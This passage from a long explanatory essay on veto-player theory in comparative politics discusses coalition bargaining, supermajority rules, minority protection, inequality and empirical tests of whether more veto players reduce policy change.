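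Averaging is more plausible when doing nothing would be terrible for both sides. If a budget expires and agencies lose their money, the president and the legislature may each prefer anything between 30 and 70 to no budget at all. They then have to settle somewhere in that range, and a weighted average is a reasonable guess. Vetoes can also keep a moderate policy in place, but they protect a policy far from the centre equally well, as the company tax example showed.

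Parties may also respond to the averaging by taking more extreme positions than they otherwise would. A president who wants 60 and faces a legislature at 30 has to push for 80 to get it, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. The resulting policy could still be moderate. *Polarized platforms and moderate policies with checks and balances* (2000) examines this combination.

It is hard to test whether voters balance, because a party that has just won an executive office has probably had an unusually good year and would tend to fall back at the next election anyway. In *Gubernatorial Midterm Slumps*, Folke and Snyder (2012) got around this by comparing American states where a party had barely won the governorship with states where it had barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of states should be alike in most other ways. Voters also could not have balanced in advance,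 because nobody could be confident who would win.

The governor's party later lost an average of about 3.5 percentage points of its share of seats in the state legislature. Much of the variation in these losses fits two explanations, that voters were balancing the parties and that they were judging the state's economy. Folke and Snyder give the two about equal weight. This is good evidence that some voters turn against the party in power for reasons other than its performance.

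It is less clear whether those voters are doing anything like the calculation in the model. *A Gubernatorial Helping Hand?* (Erikson, Folke and Snyder, 2014) found that a presidential candidate loses 3 to 4 points in a state that has a governor from the same party. A 2012 version of the paper suggested a form of balancing as one possible reason. But a president doesn't need a governor's consent to sign a federal law, so there is no single policy for these voters to average. They may just dislike one party holding too many offices. *Divided We Vote*, which covers 30 years of state data, found only conditional support for Alesina and Rosenthal's account. Voters favoured divided government after spending had risen relative to tax revenue, and unified government after incomes and employment had worsened. This evidence is about votes and doesn't show whether divided governments adopt policies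 in the middle.

### Sharing power in one body or across several

Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist, made a broader case in *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), which compared 36 countries. He contrasted majoritarian democracies, where a bare majority governs, with consensus democracies, which try to include as many people as possible in decisions. Consensus democracies had higher turnout, more women in parliament and governments closer to the median voter. These advantages were associated mainly with proportional representation and coalition government, and not with federalism and strong second chambers, which also divide power.

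That difference is hard to explain if vetoes as such make policy moderate, since a coalition partner and a second chamber can both block a policy. Markus Crepaz, working partly with Vicki Birchfield, offered an explanation. He called veto players "collective" if they share responsibility within one body, as parties in a cabinet do, and "competitive" if they oppose each other from separate institutions. Cabinet colleagues have to keep working together, and voters may blame all of them if they achieve nothing. A president and a hostile chamber can each block the other and hope that the other gets the blame. Crepaz and Birchfield expected a larger number of collective veto players to increase redistribution, and competitive ones to limit it.

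Ganghof objects that coding veto players as consensual or competitive has no clear basis. Under Crepaz's indicators, an opposition party whose votes are needed in Denmark's single-chamber parliament counts as consensual, while one whose votes are needed in Australia's Senate counts as competitive. Both parties are outside the government and can stop its bills. There might be a good reason to classify them differently, but Crepaz doesn't give one.

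Ganghof also finds the theory behind the coding vague. Crepaz mentions logrolling, in which parties trade support for each other's projects, but that hardly explains why money would go from rich to poor. It doesn't easily explain higher spending either, since disciplined parties could agree on the size of the budget before they start trading. Even if collective veto players increase redistribution, that makes policy more moderate only where the median citizen wants more redistribution.

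### What coalition partners do to each other's bills

Coalition governments allow a more direct test, because a minister from one party drafts a bill and the other parties can then change it. Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, compared three ideas about who determines policy. Suppose a minister's party wants policy at 70 on a left-right scale and has 40 percent of the coalition's seats, while its partner wants 50 and has 60 percent. The partner is also the median party in parliament, so neither the parties to its left nor those to its right have a majority without it. If ministers decide, policy will be 70. If the median party decides, it will be 50. If the partners compromise in proportion to their size, it will be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

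Martin and Vanberg studied 1,109 government bills introduced in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands between the early 1980s and the early 2000s. They could not measure the policy position of each final law, so they counted how many articles parliament had changed, added or deleted. They assumed that a minister's draft matches the position of the minister's party, since ministers can use bills to show supporters what the party stands for. If the final law is a compromise, parliament should have to rewrite more of a draft when the minister is further from that compromise.

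Bills were changed more when the minister was further from the compromise. The party positions came from expert surveys that used a 20-point scale. For an average bill of 24 articles, moving the minister from almost no distance to 4 points away from the compromise raised the expected number of changes from 5.4 to 8.1. Moving the minister the same distance from parliament's median party raised it from about 5.2 to 6.5. When Martin and Vanberg put both distances into one statistical model, the effect of distance from the compromise hardly changed, but the effect of distance from the median party was no longer distinguishable from zero. Distance from the opposition made no clear difference either, even where a minority government needed opposition votes.

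Counting changed articles measures how much a bill changed but not in which direction, so the test is indirect. It is still fairly strong evidence that partners use their power to rewrite each other's bills as well as block them. Whether the result is moderate depends on what it is compared with. In the example, the partner pulls policy from 70 to 58, but parliament's median party wanted 50. Martin and Vanberg conclude that coalition policy is often further from the median than earlier research on representation had assumed.

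The weights matter here too, and *Coalition policy in multiparty governments* (Albarello 2023) disputes that they are proportional to party size. It compares party manifestos with the joint programmes of 107 coalitions in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998. In its model, a party's weight depends on its seat share raised to a power estimated from the data. A power of 1 would make influence proportional to size, and a power of 0 would make all partners equal. Albarello could reject 1 but not 0. Earlier studies could easily have mistaken the extra influence that comes from leading the government for an effect of size, because the prime minister usually comes from a large party.

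Equal weights weaken the case for moderation. If a party at 50 has 90 percent of the coalition's seats and its partner at 90 has the other 10 percent, proportional weights put policy at 54, but equal weights put it at 70. A small party at the edge can therefore pull a centrist government a long way. Albarello also found moderate evidence that parties nearer parliament's median get more influence, which would offset some of this. He mainly studied the programmes that governments announced, while Martin and Vanberg studied what happened to bills, so both could be right about different stages of policymaking.

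Coalition parties also have to enforce a compromise after they agree on it. The minister who drafts a bill usually knows more about the subject than the other parties do, and can move the bill back towards what the minister's own party wants. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, argued that coalition partners use parliament to correct this. The three parliaments in their 2014 study are well equipped to do so because they have specialised committees that can hold hearings and propose amendments. Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, examine newer theories under which policy should reflect a compromise among all the governing parties if institutions like these can enforce one. Without such institutions, a minister can more easily ignore the deal.

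Enforcement has drawbacks. König, Lu and Silva (2025), in *Learning to Govern Together in Representative Democracy*, point out that hearings and delays can make a minister look incompetent. A minister who has been through this may hold back later bills, which may leave too little time to pass some of the agreed programme before the next election. In Angela Merkel's last government, the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats carried out about 80 percent of the pledges in their coalition agreement, but the Christian Democrats kept challenging bills from Social Democratic ministers, especially towards the end. After the 2021 election the same parties could have formed another comfortable majority, but the Social Democrats chose the Greens and the Free Democrats, even though their policies were further apart.

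## The case that vetoes protect whoever gains from the status quo

When parties bargain over a bill, a party that likes the existing policy can refuse every offer and lose nothing. A party that the policy hurts must offer the others something in return for their consent or go on being hurt. Critics of vetoes start from this inequality. Suppose landlords and tenants can each veto changes to rent law. If the law already favours landlords, tenants can block changes that would make it worse for them, but they can't improve it without the landlords' consent.

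The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only simple majority rule meets four conditions for a fair choice between two options, including that the rule treats all voters alike and treats both options alike. Supermajority rules also treat all voters alike, as their defenders point out (for example, in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*), but they favour the status quo and therefore the voters who prefer it.

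### How often five people get what they want

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, compared voting rules by how often a member of a group should expect to get their way. Suppose five people vote on a proposed change, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose it, whatever the others think. Under majority rule, one of them, Maria, gets what she wants if at least two of the other four agree with her. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely ways those four can vote, so she gets her way 69 percent of the time.

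If the change needs all five votes, Maria always wins when she opposes it. When she favours it, she wins only if the other four also favour it, which happens one time in 16. Since she is equally likely to be on either side, she gets her way 53 percent of the time.

| Votes needed | When she wants the change | When she opposes it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 31% | 94% | 63% |
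| 5 of 5 | 6% | 100% | 53% |

If the group never changed anything, Maria would still get her way half the time, so unanimity is barely better for her than having no vote. Taylor (1969) proved Rae's result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

The result assumes that nobody is indifferent, that everyone cares equally about every issue, and that wrongly changing a policy is as bad as wrongly keeping one. Rae noted that a conservative might think an unwanted change is worse. For these five people, majority rule gives Maria an unwanted change 5 times in 32 and denies her a wanted one just as often. Requiring four votes cuts the unwanted changes to 1 in 32 but raises the denied ones to 11 in 32, so it is better than majority rule only if an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as a denied one. Unanimity is best only if an unwanted change is more than four times as bad.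 By the same arithmetic, two votes out of five should be enough to pass a change if a denied change is more than one and a half times as bad as an unwanted one.

The assumption that people vote independently is harder to defend, because some of them can gain by voting together. Rae pointed out that three of the five could settle each question by majority among themselves and then vote as a bloc. Each of the three would get their way 75 percent of the time, while the two left out would get theirs only half the time, slightly less than under unanimity. If the three also wanted the same things, they would win every vote and become the lasting majority faction that Madison feared.

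### Why a minority might prefer majority rule

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects even the worst-off minority better than any other rule. On this view, the greatest danger for a minority is a harmful policy that it can't overturn. To overturn one under majority rule, it needs enough allies to make up just over half the votes. A supermajority rule requires more allies, so raising the threshold can only add to the policies the minority can't overturn. Lowering the threshold below half would not work either, because different groups could then pass contradictory laws.

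Requiring more votes to pass a law can even take away a small group's influence. Suppose eight legislators belong to three groups, two with three members and one with two, and each group wants something different. If a law needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the small group is as useful an ally as either large group. If a law needs six, both large groups must support it and their votes are enough, so neither has any reason to offer the small group anything. If a law needs seven, every group has a veto, and the small group can change an existing policy that hurts it only if both large groups agree.

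McGann thinks the instability of majority rule, which theorists often treat as a defect, protects minorities. A party outside the government can offer one of the governing parties a better deal, so the government has a reason not to treat the outside party too badly. Refusing to compromise is also risky when the others can find another partner. Under unanimity they need everyone's agreement, so a party may gain by holding out.

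McGann's argument that shifting majorities protect minorities is a good one where several different groups could realistically govern together. It is much weaker where one ethnic group has 60 percent of the votes and always votes together, because the minority has no potential partners to bargain with. Shifting majorities can also repeal the laws that protect a minority as easily as the laws that harm it. McGann's standard is whether a group can overturn a bad outcome, but overturning a decision does little for people who have already been expelled or executed.

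### Veto players and economic inequality

If vetoes protect people who gain from existing policy, countries with more vetoes might redistribute less income. In *Comparative Perspectives on Inequality and the Quality of Democracy*, Stepan and Linz (2011) counted "electorally generated" veto players, meaning those whose power to block comes through elections, in 23 long-standing democracies with advanced economies. Counting one country as half in each group, 12.5 countries had one such player and 7.5 had two. Switzerland and Australia had three. Only the United States had four: the House, the Senate, the president and the states, three quarters of which must approve a constitutional amendment.

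Stepan and Linz report a strong correlation between the number of these veto players and inequality, which they measure by the Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has all of it). The lowest American figure on record was .388, in 1968. According to a passage that Farrell quotes in *How Enduring Is American Economic Inequality?*, France, Britain, Sweden and Finland were all between .20 and .25 in the mid-1970s. Canada, the most unequal of the seven other countries with comparable data, was at .36. Stepan and Linz also argue that extra vetoes delay the introduction of welfare programmes, which fits Immergut's account of Swiss health insurance.

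The correlation is only weak evidence that vetoes cause inequality. Just three countries have more than two veto players, and they differ from the rest in many other ways. The fourth American veto player has no say over ordinary tax and welfare laws, so the United States has three for those laws, as do Switzerland and Australia. The count also seems to leave out coalition parties, since otherwise far fewer countries would have only one veto player. Broad coalitions usually governed Finland in the 1970s, when it was among the most equal countries.

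American inequality also rose to .469 by 2009, but the country had the same four veto players throughout, so their number can't explain the rise by itself. They may still have stopped the government from responding as the economy changed, which is a form of policy drift. Public opinion is another possible cause. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, complained in The American Prospect that Stepan and Linz had not engaged with public opinion research that was less convenient for their argument. If voters don't want much redistribution, a country could have little of it even without vetoes.

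Causation could also run the other way, from inequality to vetoes. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that outgoing authoritarian regimes helped write most of the world's democratic constitutions. Rich people who expect to lose elections have a reason to ask for vetoes beforehand. Reverse causation would weaken the claim that vetoes produce inequality, but support the claim that they often serve people who are already powerful.

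### Which limits on majorities protect democracy

Most critics of vetoes accept some limits on majorities. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue for "a robust but minimalist countermajoritarianism", which means strong limits on majorities in a few areas and none elsewhere. They would not let a majority override individual liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote, or the democratic process itself. They also argue that whoever wins a majority in an election should always govern, and that a majority of legislators should always be able to pass ordinary laws.

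In Thailand's 2023 election, the opposition Move Forward Party came first and formed a coalition holding 312 of the 500 seats in the elected chamber. But 250 senators appointed by the military also had a vote for prime minister and helped defeat the party's candidate. In Chile's first election after military rule, the centre-left won 22 of the 39 elected Senate seats, but nine senators appointed by the old regime gave the right a majority. Levitsky and Ziblatt group the American filibuster with these appointed senators because it lets a party with a minority of seats block laws that threaten nobody's rights.

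The democratic process needs protection because a majority can use its power to make sure it never loses again. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party imposed a new constitution, packed the constitutional court and redrew the electoral districts. In Argentina, Juan Perón's party won 109 of the 158 seats in Congress in 1946, removed three of the five Supreme Court judges and made it a crime to disrespect the government. Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest protecting the basic rules by requiring that any change win either two-thirds majorities in two chambers or the approval of two successive parliaments. The second requirement looks safer, since Fidesz and Perón's party each held over two thirds of the seats in the chambers they controlled.

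The political scientist Barry Weingast gives a reason to protect powerful minorities too. If a majority can threaten such a minority's vital interests, the minority may decide that it is better off without democracy. Weingast's example is Chile, where landowners feared for their property under Salvador Allende, an elected socialist president, and supported the coup of 1973. Allende never had a majority in Congress, however, so Chile is an odd example of democracy without restraints. Weingast's reasoning also implies that the minorities able to do the most damage should get the most protection, and that a poor minority with no allies in the army should get none.

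Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that many countries have removed such protections without harm. Norway began direct elections to parliament in 1906, ended the extra representation of rural areas in 1952 and abolished its upper chamber in 2009. In 2024 it scored 98 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Sweden, which also have a single elected chamber, scored between 97 and 100. These examples show that stable democracies can do without many vetoes, but not that every country can. All five countries are rich and have fairly low inequality, and Levitsky and Ziblatt think that low inequality makes elites less afraid of losing elections.

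Meyer-Resende (2026), in *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?*, objects that Levitsky and Ziblatt make majority rule the core of democracy and so cast suspicion on choices that countries made in good faith, such as giving every state equal representation in a federal upper chamber. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2026), in *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, reply that they object to designs that systematically let a partisan minority thwart or rule over a majority, such as extreme differences in how many people each legislator represents. The remaining dispute is about how unequal representation has to be before it becomes undemocratic, which a general principle can't settle.

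### The cost of reaching agreement

The best-known economic defence of requiring more than a majority starts from a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which votes they will win. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, argue that this person faces two problems. One is that others can pass decisions that harm them. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, everyone would order too many and everyone's taxes would rise. This harm shrinks as more people must agree, and it is zero under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that harms them.

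The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must consent. Suppose a new drain would make five neighbours better off by $5,000 in total. If any four can approve it, they can go ahead without a neighbour who demands most of the gain. If all five must agree, each can hold out for nearly the whole $5,000, and they may never build the drain. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect this cost to rise sharply near unanimity. In their argument, the best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and there is no special reason for that rule to be a simple majority.

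Buchanan and Tullock take the harm from keeping a bad policy into account by including deals that never happen in the cost of reaching agreement. But they measure the harm that others can impose against the rights a community has already defined and accepted. In a society that accepted slavery, those rights included owning people, so a rule close to unanimity would have protected the owners.

Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, compares a veto to a property right, since an owner can always refuse to sell. He has some sympathy for the old Polish parliament, where a single noble could end the session and void everything it had done. He suggests that there may be worse ways for a country to fall than through weak government, though most people blame that rule for Poland's downfall. He also wonders how different American history would have been under John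 C. Calhoun's plan to give each major interest in society a veto. Calhoun was defending the slave states, so slavery would probably have lasted longer under his plan.

The case for vetoes is much stronger when they cover only basic rights. Buchanan and Tullock themselves recommend something close to unanimity for changes to basic human and property rights, where a person could lose a great deal, and easier rules for most ordinary government work, such as schools and fire safety. In Rae's example, unanimity was best only if an unwanted change was more than four times as bad as being denied a wanted one. That is much easier to believe about a law that lets the government jail its critics than about a parking rule. McGann's argument also depends on some rights being protected, because a minority can't find allies and overturn a policy if the majority has banned its party.

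A veto over basic rights can also work in one direction only. A court may be able to strike down limits on free speech without being able to stop parliament from extending it, whereas a second chamber with a general veto can block both kinds of law. But people disagree about what counts as a basic right. In the early twentieth century, the US Supreme Court struck down laws on child labour, working hours and wages, often on the grounds that they violated freedom of contract. Levitsky and Ziblatt regard those rulings as interference with ordinary legislation, but the judges believed they were protecting a right.

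## The case that incentives and bargaining matter more than the number of vetoes

In Tsebelis's basic model, a veto player accepts any improvement on the status quo and refuses any loss, but real parties often do neither. An opposition party may reject a bill it likes because passing it would help the government win the next election, and a party may accept a bill it dislikes in return for one it wants. If such motives are common, the number of vetoes and the distances between players are a poor guide to how much policy can change.

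### Ganghof's three problems

Ganghof thinks it almost self-evident that people who can veto a policy will use that power for their own ends. The hard part is showing who really holds a veto, whether different vetoes are alike, and what veto holders want.

A constitution doesn't always settle who holds a veto. Tsebelis expects most constitutional courts to add no further constraint on policy, because governing parties appoint judges whose positions they know. Ganghof replies that parties and judges can share a goal and still want different laws. In Germany, both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties weigh that principle against budgets, elections and economic efficiency, and almost always want exceptions. The Constitutional Court has to consider what is legally defensible, so it may insist on equal treatment. Ganghof found that the court became a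 crucial veto player on taxes.

Vetoes with the same legal force can also differ in how much they obstruct governments. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) compared seven upper chambers and a Finnish rule that let a third of parliament delay a law until after the next election. They scored each on six features that might make it more of an obstacle, such as whether it could dismiss the government. The German Bundesrat and the Australian Senate scored 2, and the other six institutions scored 4. Control of a high-scoring institution made a potential coalition more likely to form, but control of a low-scoring one did not. Countries were also more likely to weaken or abolish the high-scoring institutions, as Finland, Sweden and Belgium did.

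Eight institutions are a small sample to generalize from. The index also weights all six features equally, although Ganghof had criticized an earlier index for adding up different vetoes in much the same way.

### How a veto story can fit almost any outcome

Researchers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what people do. If they infer them from the decision they are trying to explain, the explanation becomes circular. They can conclude that the veto players' preferences were close together when a bill passes, and that one player's were far from the others' when it fails. Ganghof says that researchers can virtually always find a veto explanation if they are flexible enough about what the players want and which groups count as players.

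Ganghof discusses a study of pension reform by Giuliano Bonoli. The British government seemed to make significant concessions on its original plan, although it was supposed to be powerful enough to do what it liked. Bonoli divided the government into separate players so that vetoes could explain the concessions. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have formed a better idea of what the reform would cost or how many votes it would lose. The concessions fit both explanations, but cabinet papers might help to decide between them if they showed either that a minister had threatened to block the plan or that new cost estimates had changed people's minds.

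Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by taking parties' positions from manifestos or expert surveys that predate the decision. But these sources mostly record general attitudes. Researchers can learn little about which company tax rate a party would accept from its place on a scale from "cut taxes" to "raise spending".

Preferences about policy also depend on beliefs about what the policy will do. A party with an unchanged goal of economic growth may move its ideal point from a 30 percent tax one year to a 25 percent tax the next because it has learned that companies are moving abroad. Tsebelis holds ideal points fixed, so he would expect such a shock to leave a divided government unable to change policy, when it might instead bring the parties together.

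### Why an opposition party may refuse an improvement

Ganghof also questions how Tsebelis treats minority governments, which hold fewer than half the seats and need votes from other parties. Tsebelis doesn't count the opposition parties as veto players. He expects a minority government to sit near the centre and control the agenda, so it can usually find some party that prefers its proposal to the status quo.

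Suppose the status quo is 100, the government's ideal point is 85 and the opposition party's is 50. If the opposition cares only about policy, it will accept 85, because 85 is closer to 50 than 100 is. The government gets its ideal policy, so the opposition's veto makes no difference.

But voters tend to credit the government when something gets done, so the opposition party may want a larger improvement to make up for helping its rival. Ganghof measures this with the sacrifice ratio, which divides the furthest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept by the distance between its ideal point and the status quo. Here the status quo is 50 away from the opposition's ideal point. With a ratio of 0.6, the party will accept a policy at most 30 away, so it accepts nothing above 80.

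| Opposition's sacrifice ratio | What it accepts | What the government can get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 0 and 100 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 35 to 65 | no agreement |

At 0.6 the government has to concede five points, so the opposition has an effective veto that it lacks under the standard theory. At 0.3 the two cannot agree, because the government prefers the status quo to anything below 70, so policy stays at 100 even though both want it lower.

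In *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, Ganghof and Bräuninger derive a party's sacrifice ratio from two quantities. The first, σ, is how much the party benefits, in votes or office, from changing a status quo it dislikes. The second, γ, is how much it suffers politically for each unit of distance between the new policy and its ideal point. If *i* is the ideal point, *q* the status quo and *x* the proposal, the party accepts when (1 + γ)|*x* − *i*| is less than (1 + σ)|*q* − *i*|. The sacrifice ratio is therefore (1 + σ)/(1 + γ). If σ is 0 and γ is two thirds, the ratio is 0.6.

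The ratio can also be above 1. At 1.2, a party at 50 would accept a move from 100 to nearly 110, even though this takes policy further from what it wants. A party might do this to stay in government. Ganghof and Bräuninger expect governing parties to have the highest ratios, followed by parties with no prospect of joining a government, and then opposition parties that hope to govern next.

In the 1980s, Poul Schlüter led centre-right minority governments in Denmark. On taxes and spending, the Social Democrats stood to their left and the anti-tax Progress Party to their right. If the parties' preferences lay on a single left-right line, one of those two parties should have welcomed any change the government proposed. Yet in late 1983 the Progress Party withdrew its support for the budget and the government fell, even though many of the government's proposals were clearly better for that party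 than the existing high taxes. To pass the 1988 budget, the government had to make large concessions to the Social Democrats.

Finland's governing parties were much more accommodating. From 1995, their coalition ranged from the Left-Wing Alliance to the conservatives. One Green politician called its programme "in many respects a catastrophe", but said a party had to grab power when offered it.

The Australian Senate is a better comparison, because the chamber and its formal veto stayed the same while different parties controlled it. In 1975 the main opposition parties had enough seats to block the government's budget, and the deadlock ended in the prime minister's dismissal. In later years the deciding votes often belonged to the Australian Democrats, a small party with almost no chance of winning seats in the lower house. During the 1998 election campaign, the Democrats opposed a new tax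 on goods and services. After the government won, they accepted the tax in exchange for changes such as an exemption for basic food.

Ganghof and Bräuninger don't regard these cases as decisive, and they didn't try to estimate anyone's ratio. The ratio can bring back the circularity that Ganghof complained about, because a researcher can explain any refusal by assuming a low ratio. Ganghof and Bräuninger's prediction avoids this because it depends on whether a party is in government, which a researcher can establish before the vote.

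### Deals that get round a veto

Bargaining can also make more change possible than the players' views on each bill would suggest. Suppose parties A and B each have a veto and are considering two reforms:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Reform X | +5 | −2 |
| Reform Y | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

Suppose party A wants reform X and party B wants reform Y. Each would block the other's reform in a separate vote, but both would gain from passing the two together. Tsebelis's theory allows for such package deals, but it can't predict which reforms the parties will think of combining, and that may determine whether anything passes.

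The deal is harder to make if X comes first and Y a year later. Once A has its 5 points, it would only lose 2 by passing Y. If *p* is the chance that A keeps its promise, B can expect −2 + 5*p* from agreeing, so it should refuse unless *p* is above 40 percent. B has more reason to trust A if A will need B's votes again. Keeping a veto can therefore make B more willing to accept a change now.

In *Reform Capacity* (2017), the political scientist Johannes Lindvall describes two ways to pass reforms that benefit society as a whole but hurt some people. A country can concentrate power, so that the government can ignore the losers, or share power and compensate them. In *Power Sharing and Reform Capacity* (2010), Lindvall argued that whether such reforms pass does not depend mainly on the number of veto players. Countries that share power can still reform well if one level of government controls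 all the policies in the deal and the losers are confident that they will remain veto players.

Sweden's labour law reform is an example of compensation. In December 2020, the main employers' confederation, a group of white-collar unions and the two largest blue-collar unions agreed to loosen job protection. As Lindvall recounts in *Six Obstacles for Political Reforms* (2021), the blue-collar unions had opposed the change. They accepted it because the employers promised new training and new rules on fixed-term jobs and working hours.

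Lindvall doesn't think such bargains are easy. Compensation can defeat the purpose of a reform, and administering it may take an expensive bureaucracy. Many European governments responded to unemployment in the 1970s and 1980s by encouraging early retirement, which proved so costly that it led to calls for further reform. Negotiating a deal also takes time, though less when the politicians know one another well. Negotiators may avoid concessions if their supporters are watching, so he thinks private talks help, though he recognizes that secrecy conflicts with the value people place on openness.

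The remaining obstacles concern trust. A party outside the government may fear that ministers will use their control of the bureaucracy to skew a deal in their own favour as they carry it out. Lindvall considers the fear of losing influence later the hardest obstacle, because a party that expects to become weaker may be unable to protect what it wins today.

Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, show how fear of what other parties will do with future power can make power sharing harmful in a crisis but helpful for long-term investment. Suppose a banking crisis calls for stricter regulation that only one of two governing parties likes. The other may block it because its partner could later veto a return to the old rules. When an investment requires sacrifices now for later benefits, a party governing alone may hesitate because its rivals could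 soon control the proceeds. Parties that expect to keep sharing power have less reason to fear losing that control. The advantage depends on that expectation, and the model assumes that a country that shares power today will also do so tomorrow.

Whether extra vetoes stop reforms may also depend on how cheaply a government can compensate people. In *How Reform Happens* (2026), Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer model a reformer who must get past several "veto points", which include unions and courts as well as parliaments. The more losers the reformer leaves uncompensated, the likelier each veto point is to reject the reform. Suppose the losers' total losses are half the reform's net benefit, and each veto point would reject it half the time if nobody received compensation. If the reformer chooses how many losers to compensate so as to get the largest expected benefit for society, their formulas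 give these chances of success:

| Cost of delivering $1 of compensation | One veto point | Three veto points |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 89% | 100% |
| $3.00 | 67% | 51% |

When compensation is cheap, adding two veto points makes it worthwhile to compensate everyone, so the reform is more likely to pass. Society still gains slightly less on average, because compensation uses up more of the benefit. When compensation is expensive, the extra veto points make the reform less likely to pass, as Tsebelis would expect.

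Djankov and colleagues also collected 3,590 reform attempts from 189 countries. Rich countries attempted more reforms and succeeded more often, which fits the idea that they can more easily compensate people who lose from a reform. But the data cannot separate this from other things that make reform easier. Even in rich countries, reforms that needed new laws succeeded less often (80 percent) than technological reforms such as online tax returns (95 percent).

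Even when compensation gets a reform passed, it may not reach the people the reform hurts most, because it goes to those who can block the reform. If landlords have a veto over rent law and tenants don't, a reformer has to compensate only the landlords.

### How an extra player can increase change

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, but it can change which policy the players choose from it. If the status quo is 40, the party in the childcare example whose ideal point is 50 moves policy to 50 when it decides alone. If a party at 70 also has a veto and the right to make a final offer, it can propose just under 60, which the party at 50 still prefers to 40, so policy moves nearly twice as far.

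*The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010) presents a formal model in which more veto players can encourage reform by weakening special interests that prefer an inefficient outcome. In the model, later governments are also less likely to reverse the reform.

Economists have also suggested that a mixed coalition can persuade voters more easily than one party can. Suppose unemployment benefits are 50 percent of a worker's former wage, and the government needs voters' approval to change them. Voters know that the economy has changed, but only the government knows whether the best rate for voters is now 40 or 60 percent. A left-wing party governing alone wants a rate 30 points higher than the voters' best rate, either 70 or 90 percent, so it would propose a rise in both cases.

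The voters therefore learn nothing from its proposal. A rise to 60 is equally likely to be exactly right or 20 points too high, while the existing rate is certain to be 10 points off. If a 20-point error does more than twice the harm of a 10-point error, the voters should reject the rise.

Now suppose the party governs with a centrist partner that wants 5 points less than the voters. If the voters' best rate is 60, the partner wants 55 and will accept a rise to just under 60. If their best rate is 40, it wants 35 and will refuse any rise. The voters can therefore tell from the partner's consent that they should accept the rise, so the coalition can pass a reform that the left-wing party could not have passed alone.

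This works only for some combinations of preferences. A partner that wanted a rate 15 points lower than the voters did would block every rise, even a necessary one. A left-wing party that wanted a rate only 5 points higher than the voters did wouldn't need a partner, because it would propose a cut itself when the best rate was 40.

West Germany's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 may be a real case. Critics accused Willy Brandt's Social Democrats of being too close to communism, but the more moderate Free Democrats supplied the foreign minister, and the coalition won the 1972 election. But the Social Democrats had no majority of their own, so nobody can know whether voters would have trusted them to carry out the policy alone.

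### What the simple theory has in its favour

Many of these objections add to Tsebelis's theory without replacing it. Party A has to offer B a second reform only because B can veto the first. The sacrifice ratio changes how far each party's range of acceptable policies extends within his spatial model.

Lindvall asks whether a country can adopt reforms that benefit society as a whole, while Tsebelis asks how hard it is to make any significant change, good or bad. A country could be good at negotiating beneficial reforms and still have a status quo that most governments would find hard to change.

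Ganghof acknowledges that the simplifications also let Tsebelis derive precise hypotheses and rules for counting players that other researchers can apply. Munger's review for the Independent Institute suggests that the book's most important achievement may be making it possible to compare democracies even with totalitarian systems.

A model would be more realistic if it specified each party's sacrifice ratio, what each deal requires in exchange and how far each promise is trusted, but a researcher could then adjust these values to fit nearly any result. *Vetospieler und Institutionen* (Ganghof and Schulze 2015) distinguishes the pure theory from its application and testing. A parliamentary vote can count against a claim about what a particular party will accept, provided the researcher made the claim before the vote, but it cannot refute the theory's geometry, which follows from the assumptions.

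## Do more veto players mean less change? The tests

Tsebelis's theory is about which policies the veto players would accept, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore count the laws or reforms that governments pass and check whether governments pass fewer when their veto players are further apart. But a government may pass few laws because its parties can't agree, because they like the existing laws, or because nothing has happened that calls for new ones.

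### Labour laws in the 1980s

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, used an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law to identify 75 significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. For each government, he measured the distance between its most left-wing and most right-wing parties, using experts' judgements of where parties stood. He also expected governments to pass more laws if they lasted longer or differed more from the government before them.

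The results supported all these expectations. By Ganghof's reading, the most divided government passed about one fewer law, on average, than a single-party government. That is a large difference, since the average country passed only five such laws in the whole period.

The result also depends on very few cases. Ganghof points out that the relationship is no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain. Three of them were in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

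The general left-right scale is a weak measure of what parties want from labour law. The experts' scores also stayed the same throughout the period, and Tsebelis had no measure of where each country's existing labour law stood. Ganghof doubts that such a test could count against the theory. If divided governments had passed just as many laws as united ones, researchers would probably have blamed the scale. His complaint is fair for a single test, but repeated failures with different measures would be harder to blame on measurement.

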